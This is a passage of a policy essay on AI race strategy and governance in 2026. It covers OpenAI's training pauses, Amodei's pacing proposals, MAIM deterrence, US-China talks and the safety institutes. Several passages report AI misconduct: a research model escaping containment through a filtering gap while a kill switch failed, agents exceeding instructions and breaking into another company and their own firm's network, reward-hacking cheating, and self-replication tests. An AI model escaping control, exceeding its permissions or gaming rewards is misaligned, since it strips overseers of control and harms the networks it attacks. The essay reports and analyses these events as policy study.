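The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI announced a second pause a few days later, hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that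 it expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI itself chose when to stop, set the conditions for restarting and was the judge of whether it had met them. No outside body appears to have had the power to refuse a restart. After July, OpenAI wrote clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles the emergency procedure in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, but she would have given the restart decision to a board with legal powers.

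The American government did not offer to take on that role. After meeting Xi Jinping that week, President Trump agreed to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon quotes him as saying, "We're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way". Advocates of a lead expect it to allow a pause, but Trump gave it as a reason not to slow down.

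### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei had once put more weight on the danger of falling behind. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he said the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies was "absolutely correct". But on 12 September he called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. If unchecked, this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions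 of dollars of damage.

By pacing, Amodei means that companies continue to train models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders confirm this. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
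2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Evaluators present during training might have noticed the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May. They could report what they saw, but the plan as Amodei summarises it does not let them halt a run.

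The second step deals with the race inside the coalition, which he had left mainly to laws and industry standards in his earlier essays. He warns that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies.

Amodei also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. He saw little sense in a pause then, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study that behaviour. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. This is a judgement about the pace of research, and he gives no calculation for it.

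He says that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. The newsletter article *America First* suggests two ways this might work, which it calls speculative. A slowdown among American companies would probably also slow the foreign open models that follow them. Companies could also delay releasing new capabilities without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. But delaying releases would do little to prevent an accident like the one in July, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

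In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to the industry pacing itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order. However, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, so it had some appeal for his competitors. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff, though agreement among the companies might be hard to reach.

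On 30 November Amodei turned part of the plan into proposals for American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The government would be able to block a model's internal training and use as well as its release. This is an important change from Anthropic's earlier framework, which proposed no power to stop a training run.

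### How much time the plan would buy

The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could make this waiting period much longer. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a simulation by the AI Futures Project to estimate how long such a rule would delay particular capabilities. The 2013 model is instead about how much risk a leader accepts. If the 60-to-90-day period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by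 about four. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would produce only two or three days of delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These figures are all medians from wide ranges, and they depend on disputed assumptions about how fast AI can speed up its own development. But even the longest delay is less than half of the first year Amodei hoped to gain, so he would need a much longer waiting period, or several other measures on top of it.

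Lifland thinks alignment needs many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough, and he criticises the company for racing towards superintelligence while urging others to be careful. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that America's advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

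These positions differ less than they seem to. A lead of several months could allow time for a two-month waiting period but not for ten years of alignment research. A coalition that relies on its lead for safety must therefore assume either that alignment is nearly solved or that the lead will grow a great deal.

### What to measure

Companies that agree to slow down need a way to tell whether everyone is doing so. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its prediction error. A lower loss usually means a stronger model. Companies would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

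Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

A model's loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports these examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also scored lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

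Companies could also make their perplexity figures look worse with almost no loss of capability. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit. They think the proposal would do some good, though less than other ways of pacing.

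Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI similarly found that its training had rewarded the kind of cheating that led to the break-in.

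Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also publish how they divide their computing power and how well they oversee their agents.

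Computing power is easier to count than capability, but it is an imperfect measure of it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网. A rule that began at that level would have missed them. Estimates of the coalition's lead have the same problem, because a count of chips does not show what a company has learned to do with them. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.

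Another option is to cap the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. A company might then relabel this work as safety research or product development. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work, while letting companies use their remaining chips for safety and for serving customers.

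Any of these limits would need inspectors, and competition makes inspection harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, since publishing a research shortcut could speed up the race. But the redactions mean that a competitor deciding whether to slow down has to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence.

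### Did they slow down because they were ahead?

Events in 2026 give supporters of the coalition designs some encouragement. OpenAI stopped training twice in three months, at real cost and apparently without a legal order. It also held back a model that it could have sold. Anthropic let outside evaluators in, and the heads of both companies called for a slower pace. These decisions count against the strongest version of Aschenbrenner's view that commercial competition would push laboratories ahead regardless.

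Sceptics can answer that the companies acted late. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, but the company did not begin stopping the dangerous tests until 19 July. By then its agents had broken into another company and taken over part of OpenAI's own network. The pauses also followed public disclosures, resignations and warnings from former researchers, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. If the companies paused because of this pressure, they may resume when it eases.

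OpenAI's pause is also hard to attribute to a lead. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, at least commercially, when OpenAI was pausing. In the 2013 model, a leader can be careful because the others are far behind, whereas OpenAI slowed down from behind, after an accident of its own. This suggests that a company may accept a temporary pause without being ahead, which is good for safety but weakens the case for a lead as the way to achieve it.

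A lead should matter more when the delay is long. A pause of a week or two would use up little of a several-month lead, and OpenAI could end its pauses as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs. Aschenbrenner's example was a three-month delay when the evidence of danger was ambiguous and a rival had just stolen the weights. No company or government faced that decision in 2026.

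## How would an excluded rival respond?

Plans that depend on a lead usually treat the rival as a slower competitor that may copy or steal but won't try to wreck the leader's project. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expected China to accept terms once its position was weak enough. But Aschenbrenner also thought superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed government that believed this about a rival's project would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished.

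### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a strategy built around this danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt co-wrote the defence coalition plan, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a rival's project threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails, because success would give the rival weapons that nobody can resist, and losing control of the AI would put everyone in danger. A state that sees such a project coming will therefore try to disable it.

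Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The attacks could start with covert operations that sabotage a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should bid for dominance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say the main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, which would leave time to intervene. They want governments to discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, agree on steps of escalation, and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. Sabotage is meant to be a stopgap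 for some years, until a more stable arrangement replaces it.

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. The third, competitiveness, would strengthen the country's economy and armed forces, for example by making more AI chips at home. Amodei's coalition would do much of this too, but under MAIM the United States would compete without trying for a decisive lead, because China could sabotage the attempt.

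The parts are awkward to combine, because laboratories would have to protect their weights from thieves while leaving their data centres open to sabotage by a rival state. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but Aschenbrenner wanted this kind of hardening. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes.

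In the strategy, loss of control is mainly a reason for one state to stop another. Unlike most coalition plans, this gives an outsider the power to interrupt an American training run. But the outsider would be a Chinese intelligence or military agency. Its job is to protect China, and it would know only what its spies had found. It might also ignore a dangerous accident in an ordinary project. For example, the model that led the break-in at Hugging Face would not obviously have looked like a bid for world dominance.

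### Can a rival see the threshold?

Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues criticised MAIM in a commentary, and Mazarr later summarised their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

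Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that the chip supply chain is fragile. This partly answers the first objection, since a hacker can delay one training run without destroying hundreds of buildings. They also argue that a threshold can be vague. American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, but they have not said how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested them.

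But an intelligence recursion could be harder to notice than a power grid failure, because it could begin gradually as researchers hand over one task after another. Amodei thinks this has already started. Experts inside a laboratory could disagree about when humans stopped making important contributions, and a foreign spy would find it even harder to tell.

Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why rivals would struggle to see each other's progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

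1. Chips and data centres are easier to count than better algorithms. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors.
2. A breakthrough may come too fast for spies to detect it and for leaders to respond.
3. Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at once.
4. Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, so it could raise tensions.

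Governments that can't see rival AI projects clearly could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this would be true in any race. That is a fair reply, but a doctrine under which each side prepares for sabotage makes a mistaken attack easier to carry out.

OpenAI's security staff took six days to notice that the company's own agents were attacking its network. If Washington had been expecting Chinese sabotage, officials might have blamed Beijing for an attack by an American company's own models. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter without anyone proving who carried out an attack, but avoiding a war by mistake would require knowing who did it.

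Critics have also asked why the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force an aggressive state to spend money on defences and might push it towards less risky methods. This would slow a determined government but might not stop it.

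Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side would gain total dominance at a single moment. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States would improve its intelligence gathering, keep up technically and make its society more resilient. It could hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

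Resilience would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also make AI harder to control. Inspectors would have more trouble finding dispersed and hidden data centres, and a badly designed backup system could make an escaped model harder to shut down. Mazarr includes a broad effort on AI alignment and control in his plan, but he assigns it to no particular institution.

### The Manhattan Trap

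Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that the case for racing defeats itself. They do not argue that superintelligence is near or that it will escape control. They take two assumptions from advocates of a race and ask what follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

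They then describe three dangers that a state would have to overcome to win.

The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack while it still can, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes will not lead to a nuclear exchange. The United States could race without a serious risk of this only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning. If rivals did not understand superintelligence, there would be no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman consider it unlikely that the United States could hide its progress, given the data centres, energy and people involved. Rivals would think they had a good chance of winning only if the race were close, and a close race leaves no time for safety.

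Anyone who wants a safety buffer faces a serious problem, because a lead long enough to allow a six-month delay is also long enough to convince the rival that it is losing.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman, like Tegmark, think an escaped superintelligence would threaten its builder too. They add that a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in ability, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress. Methods that control today's systems might fail after such a jump, and developers would have little time to invent better ones.

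The third danger, which MacAskill's shared project was meant to prevent, is that the few people commanding a controlled superintelligence could use it to end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is also restrained. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. In their example, both states get a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

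Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Restraint is worth *10q* to it, and racing is worth *2q + 1(1 − q)*, or *1 + q*. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification can be far from perfect and still keep both sides out of a race.

### Does the argument hold when one side is far ahead?

These payoffs are the same for both countries, which poorly describes a race with a clear leader. Suppose the United States thinks it would probably win and keep control of the result. It might value racing alone at 8 and racing against China at 6. It would then hold back only if it were at least 75% sure that China would too. If it valued racing alone above 10, it would race even if it were certain that China would hold back.

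A large lead can also make restraint less risky. If China cheated, the United States might catch it and restart its own project before falling behind. Raising the value of being the only restrained side from 0 to 3 lowers the confidence the United States needs that China will also hold back from 75% to 60%. The leader has less to gain from a deal but can accept one with less confidence in its rival, and we can't tell from these numbers alone which effect is larger.

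In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman consider another way to win, in which a leader gradually pulls away from everyone else without a sudden jump. This would weaken their argument about loss of control, since developers would have longer to test each new system. They think a gradual victory is unlikely because rivals would see it coming and interfere, or would copy the new methods. Amodei's chip controls are designed to prevent the copying. If the controls worked for long enough, a gradual victory would become more plausible, and so would interference by a rival that could no longer catch up.

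The historical evidence on whether an excluded rival would attack is mixed. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly on atomic bombs by spying and building its own. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that states are more willing to attack a weak country's project than a strong one's. Katzke and Futerman could reply that none of these projects threatened to disarm a nuclear power permanently.

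China may not believe that AI would give any state a decisive advantage. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they warn that an American race could provoke it to do so. They note that some experts doubt superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. But fear alone of losing its arsenal might still make a government quick to act in a crisis.

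The conclusion of *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore strongest if superintelligence arrives suddenly and both governments expect it to. If progress is slow, or Beijing thinks it will be, a large American lead is less likely to cause a war. The lead would also be less decisive, which weakens the reason for seeking it.

### Copying, competing and warning

China's publicly known response so far looks more like an effort to catch up than to stop the leader. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026)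 reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in July talks. One American official called distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A country that can easily copy the leader has less reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman describe the dilemma this creates for Washington: China keeps pace if its espionage works and may consider force if it fails. Stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls could lengthen the American lead but also take away copying, the easier of China's two responses. This is no reason to tolerate theft, but a coalition that stops it should expect China to change its behaviour.

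China has also offered other countries a different partnership. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and widen access to AI, especially for developing countries. President Xi Jinping promoted cooperation on AI again before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. The American coalition plans offer similar benefits to outer-tier countries that accept limits. Countries that can get AI from either side may choose the offer with fewer conditions, which would make strict safety standards harder to enforce.

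Official Chinese writing now treats loss of control as a serious danger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also said an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

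An essay is weaker evidence than a regulation or a cancelled training run, and Beijing would benefit if such warnings persuaded Americans to slow down. Still, Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so the essay probably isn't only propaganda for foreigners. It also gives some reason to doubt that China is relaxed about AI. A government that comes to believe in an intelligence explosion has more reason to cooperate on safety, but also more reason to sabotage a rival that seems close to one.

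### The talks between Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American wording does not limit the channel to systems far beyond human ability.

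Xi, like Trump, had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This exchange is the most useful of the aims for addressing loss of control, since a better test for deception would help laboratories in both countries. It is also the most sensitive, because a method that reveals what a model can do may help a competitor improve its own models.

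The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This appears to go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden, which covered the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. This could mean anything from a shared principle to a set of tests, so it deserves little weight until the governments publish the terms.

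On the same day, Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

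The promise about military decisions would not have affected the break-in at Hugging Face, because no army was using those models. The incident channel could have, but only after OpenAI had noticed the problem and told Washington. Suppose an American model escapes on a Monday and starts attacking servers in several countries. The company discovers this on Thursday and spends two days checking its logs. If it then informs the government, and the government decides to use the channel, Beijing gets the warning on Saturday at the earliest. That could still help Chinese companies protect their networks, but nothing announced so far lets either side inspect the other's laboratories, demand a report or stop a training run.

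### Does exclusion help or hurt safety talks?

The 2026 talks count against the simplest form of both positions. Exclusion did not prevent cooperation. The leaders discussed safety in Shenzhen even though, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new American rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips took effect that day. But the American lead did not obviously win any Chinese concession on how companies develop AI. Both governments accepted only measures that left their laboratories free to continue developing it.

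It is also hard to tell why China and the United States talked. Advocates of strength can argue that chip shortages pushed China into talks. Their critics can point to the July break-in, which gave both governments a reason to worry regardless of who was ahead. Trade mattered too. Chinese and American officials had discussed AI during economic consultations before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Some of the apparent cooperation on safety may have been part of a bargain over tariffs.

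The new chip rule may be a better test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. If pressure makes agreement easier, Beijing should become more willing to accept inspections or common limits as its companies fall behind. If exclusion makes agreement harder, Beijing should share less about its models, move data centres out of sight and put more of its AI research under military secrecy. Cyberattacks that damage American training runs, rather than steal from them, would be the clearest sign that China had given up on catching up and was trying to stop the United States instead.

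If a lead in AI produces a deal, as the strength argument claims, an American government that is comfortably ahead should also be willing to limit its own laboratories in exchange for limits on Chinese ones. Trump's refusal in September to slow AI development is evidence against that prediction.

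## Do existing institutions give loss of control an owner?

Governments have already built rough versions of several parts of these plans. By December 2026 the United States led an AI coalition with more than two dozen members, several countries ran institutes that test advanced models, and the White House had shown that it could delay a model's release. But they built most of this to deal with supply chains, hackers and hostile states. The remits of Britain's testing institute and the European Union's regulator include loss of control, but neither body can stop a training run in California.

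### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Officials from nine countries met in Washington, and seven countries signed a declaration, according to Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks*. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, once served on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the Hudson Institute notes. In 2024, that commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme to build AGI.

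*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the declaration's full text. The signatories want to cooperate on every layer of the industry, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and the most advanced models. They also intend to work together against unfair trade practices and to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". That phrase refers to control by outsiders. The declaration mentions neither AI systems escaping human control nor research to prevent it.

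The closest it comes is a statement that "trustworthy systems" are essential to the members' security and prosperity. A generous reader could take this to include models that do what their operators intend. But elsewhere the signatories apply "trusted" to partners, vendors and information networks, so they seem mainly concerned with who supplies a system. By that standard, an American laboratory would count as a trusted vendor even if its models escaped their test environments.

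By August 2026 Pax Silica had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean supports the initiative but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He found few tangible results, one of which was a plan for a pilot project in Panama to verify cargo shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out suspicious ones. The project could help customs officers find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal how a laboratory was using chips it had bought legally.

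The members' later texts take a similar approach. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a companion text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which supports "pro-growth" regulation. The signatories promise joint research on energy, minerals and chips, but none on safety. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release, they agreed to protect technologies that would be dangerous if hostile actors stole or acquired them. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Members could ask the last group to study loss of control,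 but the State Department's stated reasons for the declaration are about theft and rivals.

The coalition's funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved for the fund or how much the department had spent.

Pax Silica is also not a coalition of democracies in Amodei's sense. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are both monarchies. Kazakhstan, which offers critical minerals, joined in June. Members seem to qualify by what they can contribute and whether they are willing to side with Washington.

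The State Department may soon make that second condition explicit. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report from August, describes a draft letter to the 35 governments that signed the June statement. The draft warns that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The obvious target is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Xi Jinping launched in July, though the draft does not name China. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both initiatives. Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter, or whether it would change the wording first.

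If the department sends the letter, a country could lose its place for joining a Chinese organisation, but not for letting a laboratory train a dangerous model without supervision. In O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, the threat of expulsion was meant to enforce safety rules, but the letter would use it to enforce loyalty. It would also leave fewer countries that belong to both groups and might carry safety standards between them.

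### What changed when the institutes changed their names

The AI safety institutes are more likely to work on loss of control. The defence coalition proposed in 2024 would have developed from the British and American institutes. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names, but the changes had different effects.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's founding paper listed four subjects for it to test: dangerous capabilities such as hacking, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

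The institute published more work on loss of control after the change. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. To do this, a model would have to obtain computers and its own weights, and keep its copies running. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models still struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up lasting copies. Like other tests of capability, RepliBench does not measure whether a model would try this unprompted.

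In July 2025 the institute and partners in several countries launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. By February 2026 new contributors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had helped raise it to £27 million. It funds research that companies might neglect, though some of the money now comes from companies whose models the institute tests.

The institute said in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth £1.5 billion. These resources cover all its work, so a government worried about hackers could shift most of them away from loss of control without renaming the institute again.

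The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which began work inside the national standards agency, started with much less: Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had listed the ability to evade human control through deception among the dangers of advanced models, and it required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The American and British institutes together tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. The published results covered biology, hacking, software and AI development and, for Claude, the strength of its safeguards. They did not cover whether a model would act against its operators.

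Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess rivals' AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its instructions mention covert, malicious behaviour by AI, but as a possible risk in adversaries' systems.

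The American change was larger than the British one on paper, because the government dropped loss of control from its list of dangers, but the US had less published work on the subject to lose. CAISI's staff have since documented AI agents cheating on coding and hacking tests, which is close to what OpenAI's agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face. But alignment was still not one of CAISI's main subjects in March 2026, when CNAS's *Off Target* urged the government to add it.

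The institutes' international network also changed its name. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot compel a company or a government to do anything. Its joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, before the change, dealt with leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members were doing less joint work on loss of control than the old name implied.

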